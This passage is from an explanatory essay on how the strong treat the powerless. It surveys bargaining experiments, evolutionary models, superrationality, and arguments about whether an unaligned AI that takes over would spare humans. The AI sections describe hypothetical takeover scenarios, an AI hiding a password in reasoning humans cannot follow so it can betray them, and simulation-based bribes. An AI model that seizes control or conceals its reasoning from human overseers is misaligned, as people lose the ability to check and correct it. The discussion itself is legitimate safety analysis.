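The original model also had a technical fault, for which Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction. In the example, the problem arises when q is between about 0.07 and 0.44. If the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat, they will accept one year's payment and wait, so the elite does better to delay. But if the elite always delays, the poor do better to revolt. Neither plan is stable, so the model no longer simply predicts that the elite will extend the vote at once. That prediction does hold when threats are rarer than this, as in the table's second row.

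#### People who cannot revolt

The first row of the table applies to powerless groups. If the poor can never revolt, the elite pays them nothing, however poor they are. The model therefore gives no reason to expect concessions to children, prisoners, animals or people not yet born. It also suggests that a group can lose influence while its needs remain, as might happen to citizens whose labour a state no longer requires.

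Yet some groups gained the vote without being able to threaten a revolution. British suffragettes cut telegraph wires and bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't regard this as a serious threat to the state and credit changing social values for most of women's success in 1918 and 1928. They add that letting women vote moved little money from rich to poor. So the elite had less to lose, and a change in values could be enough. Women also had power, since they did essential work and lived with the men who could already vote.

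Groups that can threaten revolt may also use their new votes to help people who can't. British children could not force Parliament to build schools, but many more of their fathers could vote after 1867, and in 1870 Parliament committed itself to universal education. The 1832 reform had a similar effect abroad, because it gave more votes to the Dissenters, who then pressed Parliament to act against slavery. In both cases, the children and enslaved people gained protection only after people who cared about them had enough power to help.

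## Experiments on powerless recipients and on outsiders

Historical cases rarely isolate the effect of one kind of power. British children couldn't threaten Parliament in 1870, but they had fathers with votes and churches competing to teach them. In a laboratory, an experimenter can take away someone's power to refuse a deal and leave almost everything else the same.

### Giving to people who cannot refuse

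Economists do this with two games. In the *ultimatum game*, one player, the allocator, proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, the recipient. Both get their shares if the recipient accepts, and neither gets anything if the recipient refuses. In the *dictator game*, the recipient has no choice and gets whatever the allocator leaves. A purely selfish allocator would then leave nothing, as in the bottom row of the table on splitting a hundred units.

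Recipients who cannot refuse an offer get much less than those who can, but most still get something. Nelissen (2009) notes that offers in ultimatum games are usually close to an even split, and that recipients often reject offers below 30 per cent. In 2011, Christoph Engel pooled several hundred versions of the dictator game, in which recipients cannot refuse, and found an average gift of about 28 per cent. More than a third of dictators gave nothing, and about one in six split the money equally.

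The threat of rejection in an ultimatum game works only if recipients will give up money to punish a mean offer, and not everyone will. *Fairness Without Punishment* (Henrich and Henrich) reports that most villagers tested on Yasawa Island in Fiji accepted offers of zero. Allocators there were still fairly generous, presumably because of local customs about sharing. *The ‘spiteful’ origins of human cooperation* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2010) compared many societies and found that people in smaller ones gave less in the dictator game but were no less ready to reject low offers in the ultimatum game. If that pattern is general, being able to refuse gives recipients some protection almost anywhere, but how well they are treated without that power depends much more on where they live.

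The standard dictator game also doesn't let the stronger party take what the weaker party already has, which was possible in nearly all the historical cases, including those of whales and captives. John List added this option in 2007. In his basic version, each player had $5, and the dictator had another $5 to share or keep. About 70 per cent of dictators shared some of it. When List also let dictators take up to $5 from the other player, only about 10 per cent gave anything, and the average dictator took roughly $2.50. Having the option to take may let dictators feel decent for merely leaving the other player's money alone, when they might otherwise feel mean for giving nothing.

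### Slight power and no power

The ultimatum and dictator games are the two ends of a scale. Michel Handgraaf and colleagues studied the points in between in *Less power or powerless?* (2008), using a modified ultimatum game in which a refusal destroys only part of the money. If half survives a refusal, each player gets half of the share that the allocator proposed. The less a refusal destroys, the weaker the recipient. With an offer of 20 units out of 100, a refusal has these effects:

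| Share of the money that survives | Recipient loses | Allocator loses |
|---|---|---|
| None (ultimatum game) | 20 | 80 |
| Half | 10 | 40 |
| Nine tenths | 2 | 8 |
| All (dictator game) | 0 | 0 |

Offers fell as the recipient's power to do damage shrank, but recipients with no power at all were offered more than those with slight power. Bargaining theory suggests that offers should fall steadily as power shrinks.

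Handgraaf and colleagues explain this by a change in how allocators see the situation. Allocators facing a weak opponent are still bargaining and consider how little the opponent will accept, whereas those facing someone with no say at all tend to feel responsible for what that person gets. In the experiments, reported feelings of social responsibility statistically accounted for the rise in offers. These reports are weaker evidence than the offers, because people who have just been generous may describe their motives too favorably.

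Recipients did not anticipate this. They preferred more power to less, expected to get more if they had it, and particularly disliked having none. Given the choice, they would have picked slight power over powerlessness and ended up with less money. Preferring more power was still sensible over most of the range, since dictators generally give less than allocators in ordinary ultimatum games, where recipients can veto the offer.

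Slight power may make a recipient look like an opponent in other ways. *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining* (2011) found that some recipients lied to get better offers, and more did so when their power was low. Allocators in a weak position raised their offers instead. An allocator who expects a weak recipient to lie has a reason to be wary that doesn't apply when the recipient is powerless.

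### Stakes, need and replication

The sums in these games are small, often less than a day's wages, so the results don't show that the powerless are usually safe in the hands of the strong. A 2019 meta-analysis found that higher stakes barely changed the share allocators offered in ultimatum games but slightly reduced the share dictators gave. Even so, the stakes in those studies were tiny compared with the money at stake in a sugar plantation or a whaling fleet, and nobody's livelihood depended on the recipient getting nothing.

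Recipients in most experiments are anonymous and no poorer than the allocator, so the games may understate what people do for someone in obvious need. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman found in 1996 that dictators gave about 10 per cent to an anonymous student and about 30 per cent to the Red Cross. Charness and Rabin (2001) found that people would sacrifice money to raise other players' payoffs, especially those of the players who had least, but that they became less willing to do so when others refused to do their share.

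A powerless person's need protects them only if it moves the person with power, and sometimes it doesn't. In the study *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008), pairs of people told each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Those with a stronger sense of their own power felt less distress and less compassion as they listened. These results don't contradict Handgraaf's, because feeling powerful in general differs from having complete power over one person's payment. But they do suggest that whether people feel responsible depends on how obvious the situation makes their responsibility. List's dictators also had complete power, and most of them used it to take money.

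Much of the evidence that having no power can be better than having slight power comes from one circle of Dutch psychologists, and a more recent experiment gives the idea little support. In *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With* (2025), Gordon and Puurtinen put 256 students into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each group, one proposer divided money with three responders, who could overturn the division only by acting together. Depending on the group, joint action was easy, moderately hard, hard or impossible. Proposers divided the money more equally where it was easy or moderately hard than where it was hard or impossible, and they did so from the first round, before anyone had rejected an offer. Responders who found joint action hard grew more willing to accept unequal offers as the game went on.

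The groups in which resistance was impossible did not do noticeably well, as they should have if complete powerlessness reliably brought out a sense of responsibility in the powerful. But the games differ in important ways, and a proposer facing three people over 20 rounds may feel less responsible for any one of them than an allocator facing one person once. That difference matters outside the laboratory, because a farmer or a colonial government is responsible for thousands of powerless beings at a time.

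Neither result shows that people use all the power they have. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let recipients commit in advance to rejecting certain offers, which in theory lets them demand much more. Recipients used this power, but less than the theory predicts. The sense of fairness that limits the strong also seems to limit the weak when they gain power.

### How altruism and hostility could evolve together

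Participants in most of these games shared a university or a village with the people they paid, whereas slavers, rubber agents and settlers dealt with people they regarded as outsiders. *In-group cooperation*, which favours members of one's own group over others, may therefore explain how the same person can be generous at home and ruthless abroad.

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, argue that generosity toward one's own group and ruthlessness toward outsiders may have evolved together. They simulated a population of early humans with two hypothetical inherited traits. Altruists make sacrifices to help their own group, and parochial people are hostile to other groups. In the simulation, only people with both traits, the *parochial altruists*, will fight, because fighting requires hostility to the enemy and a willingness to risk death for others.

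Without war, selection removes both altruism and parochialism, because each trait puts the individual at a disadvantage. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, but the whole group of 26 shares that benefit, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. A tolerant person can gain up to 0.026 from a peaceful meeting with a tolerant group, through trade or help in a bad year, while a parochial person gains nothing.

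War changes this by replacing whole groups. Each generation, every group meets another. In *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007), the chance of a hostile meeting is one minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares, and the chance that hostility leads to war is the difference between their shares of fighters. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other are parochial altruists, who fight, and everyone else is tolerant. The meeting is hostile 76 per cent of the time, and a fifth of hostile meetings become wars. Each fighter on either side has a 14 per cent chance of dying in a war. The side with more fighters wins 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise the war is a draw. After a win, half of the losing side's survivors die, whether or not they fought, and the winners' children replace them.

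A parochial altruist would still leave more descendants by giving up either trait. But wars mostly happen between unequal groups, and the winners are usually groups with many parochial altruists, so the gains from victory go mainly to others of the same type. In the basic version of the simulation, no one had either trait at the start. Over thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. The shift from the peaceful state to the warlike one could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

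The warlike state required 3.6 per cent of the population to die in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate of more than three times that for early humans, so the model's level of killing is plausible. The model also needs small groups and limited movement between them, which keep groups different enough for war to select among them, and it assumes that the winners replace the losers. No one has found genes for either trait. Choi and Bowles say they have shown only that an inherited human taste for war could have evolved this way, not that it exists. They add that teaching and experience can readily redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

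In the model, which is only a hypothesis, altruists' contributions reach every member of their group, including those who contribute nothing. But the model also makes the uncomfortable prediction that parochial altruists become more common as the winners of a conflict kill more civilians who can't fight. Tolerance doesn't protect a group with nothing to offer, because in this model it benefits the tolerant only when the other group has something to give in return.

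### Punishing on behalf of a victim

Choi and Bowles were thinking partly of an experiment in Papua New Guinea, described in *Beware of the Others?* (2006). Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr recruited people from two indigenous groups that were not hostile to each other. An allocator got 10 kina, a good day's wages, and could give any part of it to a recipient who had no say. A third player got 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them to punish the allocator, who lost 3 kina for each one spent.

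This is a dictator game in which a third player can defend the recipient by paying to punish the allocator. An allocator who keeps all 10 kina and receives the full punishment ends up with 4, less than the 5 left by an equal split. A third player willing to pay enough can therefore make an equal split the better choice for a selfish allocator, even though the recipient still has no power.

In every combination of groups, third players punished more as the split became more unequal, but how much they spent depended on who belonged with whom:

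| Players from the same group | Punishment for unequal splits |
|---|---|
| Third player and recipient | Strongest |
| All three | Strong |
| Allocator and recipient | Weaker |
| Allocator and third player | Weaker |

Third players protected recipients in their own group much more than outsiders, whichever group the allocator belonged to. They were also more lenient towards allocators in their own group, but this effect was smaller. Allocators expected all this, and gave less when the third player was in their own group and more when the recipient was.

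The least protected recipients faced an allocator and a third player from the same group, like an African villager complaining to one colonial official about another. Even so, some allocators shared with outsiders and some third players paid to punish on their behalf, in all four combinations. Bernhard and colleagues noted that this is hard to reconcile with theories in which altruism evolved purely through competition between groups.

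Choi and Bowles point out that punishing an outsider also leaves the punisher's own group relatively better off, since the target loses three times what the punisher pays. It may also give the group a reputation for defending its members. Some of the punishment on behalf of insiders may therefore have been closer to a warning to the other group than to sympathy for a victim.

### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

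In 2014, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 experiments on cooperation within and between groups. They measured favouritism as *d*, the difference between how people treated insiders and outsiders divided by the spread of individual behaviour. Overall, *d* was 0.32. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more generous than one about an outsider roughly 59 per cent of the time. People did favour insiders, but many treated outsiders better than others treated their own group.

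Favouritism was weaker in dictator games (d = 0.19), where recipients are powerless, than in games where players' payoffs depended on each other's choices (d = 0.42). Much of what looks like loyalty may therefore be the expectation that insiders will cooperate in return. Nobody expects anything back from a dictator-game recipient, so being an outsider is less of a disadvantage there. Outsiders still receive less than insiders, in addition to what they lose by being unable to refuse.

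People can treat insiders better without wanting outsiders to suffer. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) designed a game to separate these two motives. Two groups of three play against each other, and each player has ten tokens. A player can keep a token for 2 units or put it into one of two pools. A token in the helping pool gives every member of the player's group 1 unit. A token in the harming pool does the same and also takes 1 unit from every member of the other group.

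If all six players keep their tokens, each gets 20 units. If they all use the helping pool, each gets 30. If they all use the harming pool, each group wipes out the other's gains and everyone gets nothing. Players contributed mostly to the helping pool and very little to the harming pool. When group members could talk before deciding, they gave more to the helping pool but not to the harming one.

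This is good news only if people have a harmless way to help their group. In a version with no helping pool, players put much more into the harming pool, because it was the only way to help their own side. Most of the stronger parties in the historical cases were in that position, or believed they were. Whalers had no wish to hurt whales but killed them for profit, and Leopold's officials could have been indifferent to the Congolese and still burned their villages for rubber.

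In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) tested favouritism on a much larger scale, asking 18,411 people in 42 nations to play a version of the prisoner's dilemma online. Each player had 10 units, each worth 2.5 minutes' pay at the average local wage, and could give any number of them to a partner, who would receive double. The partner could do the same. Everyone made 12 decisions, each with a new partner from their own nation, another nation or an unstated one.

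On average, people gave away about 41 per cent of their units. In all 42 nations they gave more to compatriots, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The overall d was 0.22, and national values ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. Romano and colleagues tested whether the rule of law, government effectiveness, religion or disease explained the variation between nations, and none did. Individuals within a nation differed far more than nations did.

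Half of the decisions were public, under a pseudonym, and half were private. People gave more in public, but the gap between what they gave compatriots and others stayed about the same. So concern for reputation doesn't seem to explain the favouritism, at least in a game like this. Players expected compatriots to give more, and those who expected this tended to show more favouritism, which fits the earlier meta-analysis.

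Most decisions involved imaginary money, but in Brazil, India and Poland, Romano and colleagues paid half of the players for real and found no difference in favouritism between the paid and unpaid players. They concluded that players were favouring compatriots rather than trying to hurt foreigners. They acknowledged that this game is a poor test of that, since no one could pay to harm a partner. The foreign partners also weren't powerless, because they had units of their own to give.

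### How weaker partners isolate bullies

Favouritism affects whom people choose to deal with, and that choice can also protect the weak from members of their own group. In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) used a simulation to test whether weaker individuals could restrain a stronger one without organising against it. Earlier explanations mostly relied on the weak forming a coalition, which takes planning and trust. In the simulation, the weak could only choose whom to visit, much as some reef fish can choose between cleaners.

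In each round, every one of 20 agents visits another. Both then decide whether to fight over a resource or yield. In their main examples, an agent gets:

| | Other yields | Other fights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fights | 1 | f if it ranks higher, 0 if lower |
| Agent yields | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Here f is the value of a fight to its winner. The agents repeat choices that have worked well for them. When rank makes little difference, they settle on a convention that avoids fights, such as hosts letting visitors take the larger share.

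Once f reaches 0.4, the top-ranked agent does at least as well by fighting as by yielding, even against another fighter, so it has no reason to follow the convention. If agents meet at random, more of them become bullies as f rises. At about 0.7 the convention collapses, and the top half of the population always fights while the bottom half always yields.

If agents can choose whom to visit, the convention survives even when f is at its highest. Agents who visit a bully get little, so almost nobody visits one, and bullies never make up more than about a fifth of the population. A bully can still visit others and take the larger share. The lowest-ranked agent becomes the most popular host. If it yields to five visitors in a round, it gets 5 × 0.4 = 2 from them and 1 from its own visit to someone who yields, for a total of 3. A bully with no visitors gets only the 1 from its own visit.

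Foley and colleagues then let rank depend on accumulated payoffs. Bullies lost their visitors, then their wealth, then their rank, and went back to cooperating. Popular hosts grew rich, rose in rank and started to bully. Over a long enough period, all agents did equally well. Payoffs took much longer to even out when agents were slow to change partners, which Foley and colleagues suggest might help explain why the rich often stay rich in real societies.

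This result is encouraging for weak parties who are useful. The weakest agent prospers because others want to visit it, since it has something to take and gives it up without a fight. Useful parties can also gain by withholding cooperation. Kelly (2023), in *What game theory can teach us about standing up to bullies*, describes a model by Xingru Chen and Feng Fu in which a weaker player refuses to cooperate fully with an extortioner. Both lose, but the extortioner loses more, and its best response is to offer a fair split. A strike works the same way, but only for people who have work to withhold.

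Foley's model also excludes the kind of treatment that powerless beings have most to fear, because no payoff in it is below zero. An agent never does better by opting out, so the host doesn't need to turn visitors away, though it couldn't if it did. If every aggressive visit instead left the host 0.4 worse off, whatever it did, the agent with five visitors would end the round with −1, and having so many visitors would harm it. Captives, whales and hens are in something like that position, since people come to them to take more than they leave.

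A being with nothing to take would escape those visits, but the others' freedom to choose their partners would not help it. Agents in the model avoid a bully because they themselves did badly when they visited it. They never observe how it treats anyone else, and they have no rule against dealing with an agent that mistreats a third party. A bully that treated every useful partner well and mistreated only a being that nobody visits would keep all its visitors.

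## Helping the weaker in the hope of help from the stronger

In Foley's simulation, a bully lost nothing by mistreating a useless agent, because no other agent had a reason to care. The Melians suggested a reason to care when they warned Athens that it might one day need mercy itself. Almost everyone is or may become weaker than someone else, so this reason could in principle protect even beings with no power.

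The Melians' warning did not protect them, and Sparta later spared Athens anyway. Such a warning gives a strong party a reason to be kind to the weak only if how it treats them affects its own fate. This could happen if a still stronger party finds out what it did and responds, or reasons in the same way and so makes the same choice.

### Being judged by someone stronger

One version of the argument, from online discussions, starts with a series of civilisations, each stronger than the last. When a civilisation meets a weaker one, it can share, which gives each a payoff of 2, or exploit it, which gives the stronger 3 and the weaker nothing. A civilisation in the middle of the series gets a total of 4 if everyone shares and 3 if everyone exploits.

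Now suppose that each civilisation treats a weaker one only as well as the weaker one has treated civilisations weaker than itself. A civilisation that exploits a weaker one then gains an extra 1 now but loses 2 if it later meets a stronger civilisation that follows the rule, so sharing is better if the chance of such a meeting is more than one half. Punishment is easy to arrange, because the punisher gets 3 by exploiting instead of 2 by sharing. But this gain also gives every strong civilisation a reason to claim that the weaker one behaved badly.

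The rule can sustain itself, as the aid that providers give can in Vanderschraaf's game, but universal exploitation can sustain itself too. The stronger civilisation also has to learn how the weaker one treated those weaker still, which may be impossible if the victims left no trace. Another online version drops this requirement and relies instead on the civilisations reasoning alike.

### Cooperating with a copy

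Suppose a player faces an exact copy of herself in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier. Whatever the copy does, she gets more by defecting. But the copy will choose as she does, so they will either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking *superrationality*, which means choosing as one would want all similar reasoners to choose, because their choices are likely to match one's own.

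Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational for her to cooperate with her copy. Causal decision theorists judge an act only by its effects. Her choice has no effect on the copy's, so they conclude that she should defect. Evidential decision theorists also consider what she can infer from her choice about the copy's, and they recommend cooperating.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if the players are not exact copies. If they make the same choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 3m on average and defecting is worth 5 − 4m, so cooperating is better when m is more than five sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

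With more players, cooperation can be worthwhile even if the players resemble each other less. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a game, adapted from Hofstadter's, in which 20 people each choose between giving $2 to everyone else and taking $5 for themselves. They get $38 each if all of them give and $5 each if none do. Giving is better if it makes each of the other 19 at least 14 percentage points more likely to give. When Hofstadter tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 of them defected, so even people who enjoy such puzzles may not reason this way.

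### Help that nobody repays

In these games, the people who benefit from a player's cooperation are also the people whose choices resemble hers. Oesterheld points out that these could be two different groups. In his "donation ladder", each person on a long list can either give $5 to the next person or keep $2. Nobody knows their own place on the list. The next person can never repay the gift, even if the game is repeated. But each player probably has someone above her who faces the same choice, and if the two reason alike, a player who gives can expect to receive.

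When a player helps the weaker in the hope of help from the stronger, help given in secret counts as much as any other. A player who only pretends to help should expect stronger players to pretend too. This differs from helping for the sake of reputation, where a player gains from seeming generous and gets nothing for helping in secret.

Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence than their own choices about what others will do. But the universe may be vast enough to contain many distant civilisations that think about such choices much as humans do, and humans' own choices are their only evidence about what those civilisations will do. He argues that each civilisation should give some weight to what the others value, because this makes it more likely that the others will do the same. This can only work among beings who care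 what happens in places they will never reach.

One of Oesterheld's examples is Luca, who believes that computation alone can't produce consciousness. Luca therefore doesn't care what happens in universes that consist only of computation, so their inhabitants can do nothing for him, though they may care about what happens in his universe. Oesterheld argues that Luca has a reason to promote their goals when he gives up little by doing so, because beings he can't help may then be more likely to promote his.

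The computer scientist Gary Drescher had already made a related argument in *Good and Real* (2006). He begins with Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take only a closed box or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the thousand. Drescher recommends leaving it, although the contents of both boxes are already settled. Bayesian Investor's review, *Good and Real* (2009), describes the book as an attempt to derive "ought" from "is" and this problem as one of the main steps. Oesterheld credits Drescher with the point that the beings one helps need not be the ones whose choices match one's own.

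The same reasoning can apply within one life. Someone who cares only about her present experience can help her future selves, who can never repay her. But if she does, her past selves probably did the same for her.

### The strongest agent on the ladder

Let c be the cost of helping the agent below, b the value of help from the agent above, and q the amount by which one's own choice raises the chance of getting that help. Helping is worthwhile when

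qb > c

Here q is an agent's chance of getting help from a stronger agent if it helps a weaker one, minus its chance if it refuses. A superior who would help in either case gives the agent no reason to be kind to anyone else. For example, q was zero if Sparta would have spared Athens regardless of what Athens had done at Melos.

On Oesterheld's ladder, helping costs the helper $2 (c) and gives the recipient $5 (b). If neighbours choose alike 80 per cent of the time, an agent who helps has an 80 per cent chance of receiving help and one who refuses has a 20 per cent chance, so q, the difference between these chances, is 0.6. Helping is worth $4 on average, and refusing is worth $3, including the $2 kept. If neighbours choose alike less than 70 per cent of the time, q falls below 0.4 and refusing is better.

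The strongest agent has nobody above it, so if it knows its position, q is zero and it refuses. If the second agent also knows its position, it can work out that the first will refuse, so it has no reason to help the third. The same reasoning applies to each agent further down. Oesterheld notes that the forty-second agent refuses only because it has thought about what the other 41 will do.

How far this unravelling goes depends on how precisely agents know their rank. Suppose they know only which group of neighbouring places they belong to. In groups of two, each of the top pair has an even chance of being the strongest. Helping brings each of them $1.50 on average (half of 0.6 × $5) and costs $2, so both refuse. Each agent in the next pair has an even chance of being directly below one of these refusers, so it refuses as well, and so does everyone further down. In larger groups, an agent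 is less likely to be the strongest:

| What each agent knows about its place | Expected gain from helping, in the top group | Cost | What agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact place | $0 | $2 | All refuse |
| One of two places | $1.50 | $2 | All refuse |
| One of four places | $2.25 | $2 | All help |
| One of ten places | $2.70 | $2 | All help |

With these payoffs, an agent should refuse if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that nobody is stronger than it is. Humans have found no sign of a stronger civilisation. A very powerful agent that had also found none might conclude that it was the strongest, or that the others were hiding. Oesterheld suggests that civilisations could have a reason to hide, because if they all advertised their power, the strongest would know it was the strongest and could stop being friendly.

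Agents could also commit to helping before they learn their places. On a ladder of 100, they get $4.95 each on average if all of them help and $2 if none do, so all of them would agree to help. The strongest agent would then regret the agreement, because it would get nothing from helping and could have kept $2. It would help only if it could not go back on its commitment, or if it followed the plan it would have chosen before it knew its place, which decision theorists call an *updateless* policy.

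### Soares's objection

People who follow this kind of decision theory sometimes hope that it would lead a powerful AI to treat humans well. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, accepts the theory but rejects the hope. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It would cooperate with a similar agent if that produced more paperclips. But it would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock "cooperates" whatever the AI does. Humans who release an AI without being able to tell how it will treat them are in much the same position as the rock.

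This is a strong objection to the idea of a direct bargain between humans and the AI, but the ladder doesn't depend on one, because the AI's choice only has to be linked to the choices of agents stronger than itself. Soares agrees that the weak could in principle be protected this way. If a tenth of the AI's opponents were rocks, and the rest cooperated only with agents that cooperate both with them and with rocks, the AI would do best to cooperate with rocks. But he doubts that the universe contains enough agents of the right kind.

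He argues that the AI would weight such agents by their wealth, because it cares only about how many paperclips they could offer. It would give humans half of the universe within its reach only if it expected more than that in return, and he doubts that all the friendly aliens together would offer so much. The AI would give up far less by leaving humans a single star, but it could still make a great many paperclips from that star, and distant benefactors would have many uses for their resources besides human survival.

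Soares thinks it more plausible that the AI would keep scans of human brains and sell them to kind aliens, who might then give the scanned people somewhere to live. He calls this charity by the aliens. The scanned people would be powerless, and the aliens would be their advocates.

A strong agent might also choose who can understand it. In one of his examples, an AI hides a password in a part of its mind too complex for humans to follow. Advanced aliens can find the password, so the AI cooperates with them, and it betrays the humans who can't. A far more advanced agent could do the same to the AI, but this gives the AI a reason to treat humans better only if it thinks its own choice is evidence about what that agent will do.

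### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi's reply, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), makes the AI's uncertainty more specific. In its proposal, a future human civilisation that controls its own AI runs many simulations of societies about to build one. If an AI takes over a simulated world and spares the people in it, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that takes over the real world would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations.

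Let s be the chance that the AI's world is a simulation. By sparing the people, the AI loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is a simulation. It should therefore spare them when 10s is greater than 1 − s, which means when s is more than one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If the reward were 100 planets, a chance of 1 per cent would be enough.

The AI would have to bind itself before it became intelligent enough to tell whether its world was real. Matolcsi would refuse to reward an AI that investigated first. This is the problem of the known position again, because an AI that knew its world was real would have no reason to spare anyone.

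Soares objected in an online discussion that success at controlling AI might be as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, in which case the few civilisations that managed it would not have the resources to save even one star for the rest. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better, especially counting from 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled. Soares also expects the successful civilisations to prefer other uses for their resources. Matolcsi concedes that the deal is bad for someone who wants the greatest total good, since it gives up several planets to save one, but says that he would accept it and expects others to as well.

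The AI in this scheme needs only ordinary self-interest and uncertainty about its situation, not superrationality. But the reward comes from people who want humans in particular to survive, so the scheme protects humans because they may have an advocate in the future. It would do nothing for hens unless somebody chose to reward the AI for protecting them too.

Another reply, from Noosphere89 (2022) in *Logical Decision Theories*, is that an infinite universe contains infinitely many humans and infinitely many hostile AIs, which makes their bargaining power equal. As a commenter on the post objected, there is no clear way to divide one infinite group among the members of another, so equal power doesn't follow.

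### Whether selection favours such agents

An agent might expect to benefit from reasoning this way and still lose out to agents that don't. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes this point about decision theories that count more than causal effects. Even if these theories maximise what an agent expects to get, agents who use them won't necessarily end up with more resources.

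Suppose helpers and refusers are scattered at random on the ladder, so that each has a 50 per cent chance of being below a helper. Helpers then get $2.50 on average, while refusers get $4.50, including the $2 they keep. If resources let agents make more agents like themselves, refusers will take over. But if helpers have an 80 per cent chance of being below another helper and refusers have only a 20 per cent chance, helpers get $4 on average and refusers get $3.

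The condition qb > c has the same form as Hamilton's rule for relatives, rB > C. In both, helping spreads if helpers receive enough of the help. For natural selection to favour helping, q has to describe who actually receives help from whom, not just an agent's belief that others think as it does. Relatives often meet the condition because they live near one another and share genes. It is much less clear why civilisations stronger than a helpful one would tend to be helpful too.

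Stronger agents could create this pattern by examining weaker ones and helping only those that help others. That would be the reputation-based version again, in which the strong have to find out how the weak behaved. People might also build such agents deliberately. Oesterheld recommends trying to ensure that future AIs reason correctly about decision theory, which he thinks would include superrational cooperation.

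### Which beings the argument covers

The argument gives a superrational agent no direct reason to help a being that does not reason this way. Oesterheld says agents can safely exclude all such beings, because a superrational agent knows the exclusion will never apply to it. The argument might cover Hume's creatures, since they could reason, but it would not cover an orphaned infant, a whale or a hen.

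He cites Drescher in warning against drawing the line any more narrowly, because an agent that excluded superrational beings weaker than itself would have reason to fear that stronger agents would exclude it too. But agents then also have reason to worry about which rule stronger agents will use to draw the line. Ignoring a hen's interests fits both the rule "ignore beings that cannot reason about such choices" and the rule "ignore beings much simpler than oneself". Stronger agents that followed the first rule would still help humans, but those that followed the second might not. Superrationality provides no way to decide which rule a stronger agent's choice would match. A person who took the second possibility seriously would have some reason to be kind to hens.

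Even beings that the argument covers may get little from it. Andrew Critch's essay *Acausal normalcy* (2023) suggests that civilisations that cannot contact each other might still converge on shared norms by working out what others would expect of them. One objection in the discussion of the essay is that powerful civilisations may settle on norms that suit themselves. Oesterheld acknowledges a similar problem with his own proposal. A compromise usually gives each party weight in proportion to its power, so a superrational billionaire's interests would count for far more than a superrational beggar's. He notes that most people would consider this unethical.

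If each agent must pay to help several weaker beings, the total cost has to stay below qb. In the earlier example qb is $3, so an agent could afford to help one being for $2, but not two beings at $2 each. If helping each one cost a cent, it could help nearly 300. The argument could therefore support a rule against harms the strong can avoid with little sacrifice, even when there are many victims, but it gives little reason to expect the strong to give up anything they value highly.

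Animals might still gain indirectly. Oesterheld imagines a distant civilisation whose billions of citizens live happily and make art but enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent beings every year. He expects that many people who care about such distant places would also care about the victims, and that many superrational agents elsewhere might judge humans similarly for how they treat animals. Humans who wanted to cooperate with those agents would then have a reason to treat animals better. The strength of that reason would depend on how many powerful minds elsewhere care about animals. Oesterheld thinks people can find at least weak evidence about what such minds value by studying how values evolve on Earth.

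## Trade and rights between humans and AI systems

Superrationality would protect people from a much stronger AI only if the AI reasoned in an unusual way. Trade would require less, because the AI would only need to want something people can supply. Sceptics often answer that humans are far stronger than ants and don't trade with them.

### What ants could sell

Katja Grace's *We don't trade with ants* (2023) lists jobs that ants could do for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops, carrying glue into cracks and checking walls for leaks. People can't get this work by force, since killing a colony yields only dirt and a few crumbs. Ants would also be cheap. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms a day, and Grace guessed that feeding them sugar would cost $5. She estimated that they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for that price,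 while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because people can't tell ants what they want or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the concepts and memory to keep an agreement. AI systems can already talk to people, so communication wouldn't be an obstacle to trade between them. But she accepts that AI may eventually do everything people do, and that people would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to people.

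Communication clearly matters, as the calls between honey-hunters and honeyguides show, but it didn't save the Melians, who spoke the same language as the Athenians. It helps the weak when a deal with them is less expensive for the powerful than force. Grace imagines ants agreeing to leave a house in return for a plate of honey. Suppose the honey costs $1 and poison costs $4. A householder who could explain the offer would save $3 by making it. If poison cost 50 cents, he would use the poison, however well the ants understood him.

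Ants that could clean pipes would have a stronger bargaining position with people, because poisoning the ants wouldn't get the pipes cleaned. Similarly, people might keep some bargaining power over an AI that wanted their work, but they would have much less over one that wanted their land or electricity, which it could take.

### Comparative advantage

Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. David Ricardo explained why in 1817, and economists call the principle *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend an hour writing programs or repairing machines:

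| | Programs per hour | Repairs per hour | Programs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
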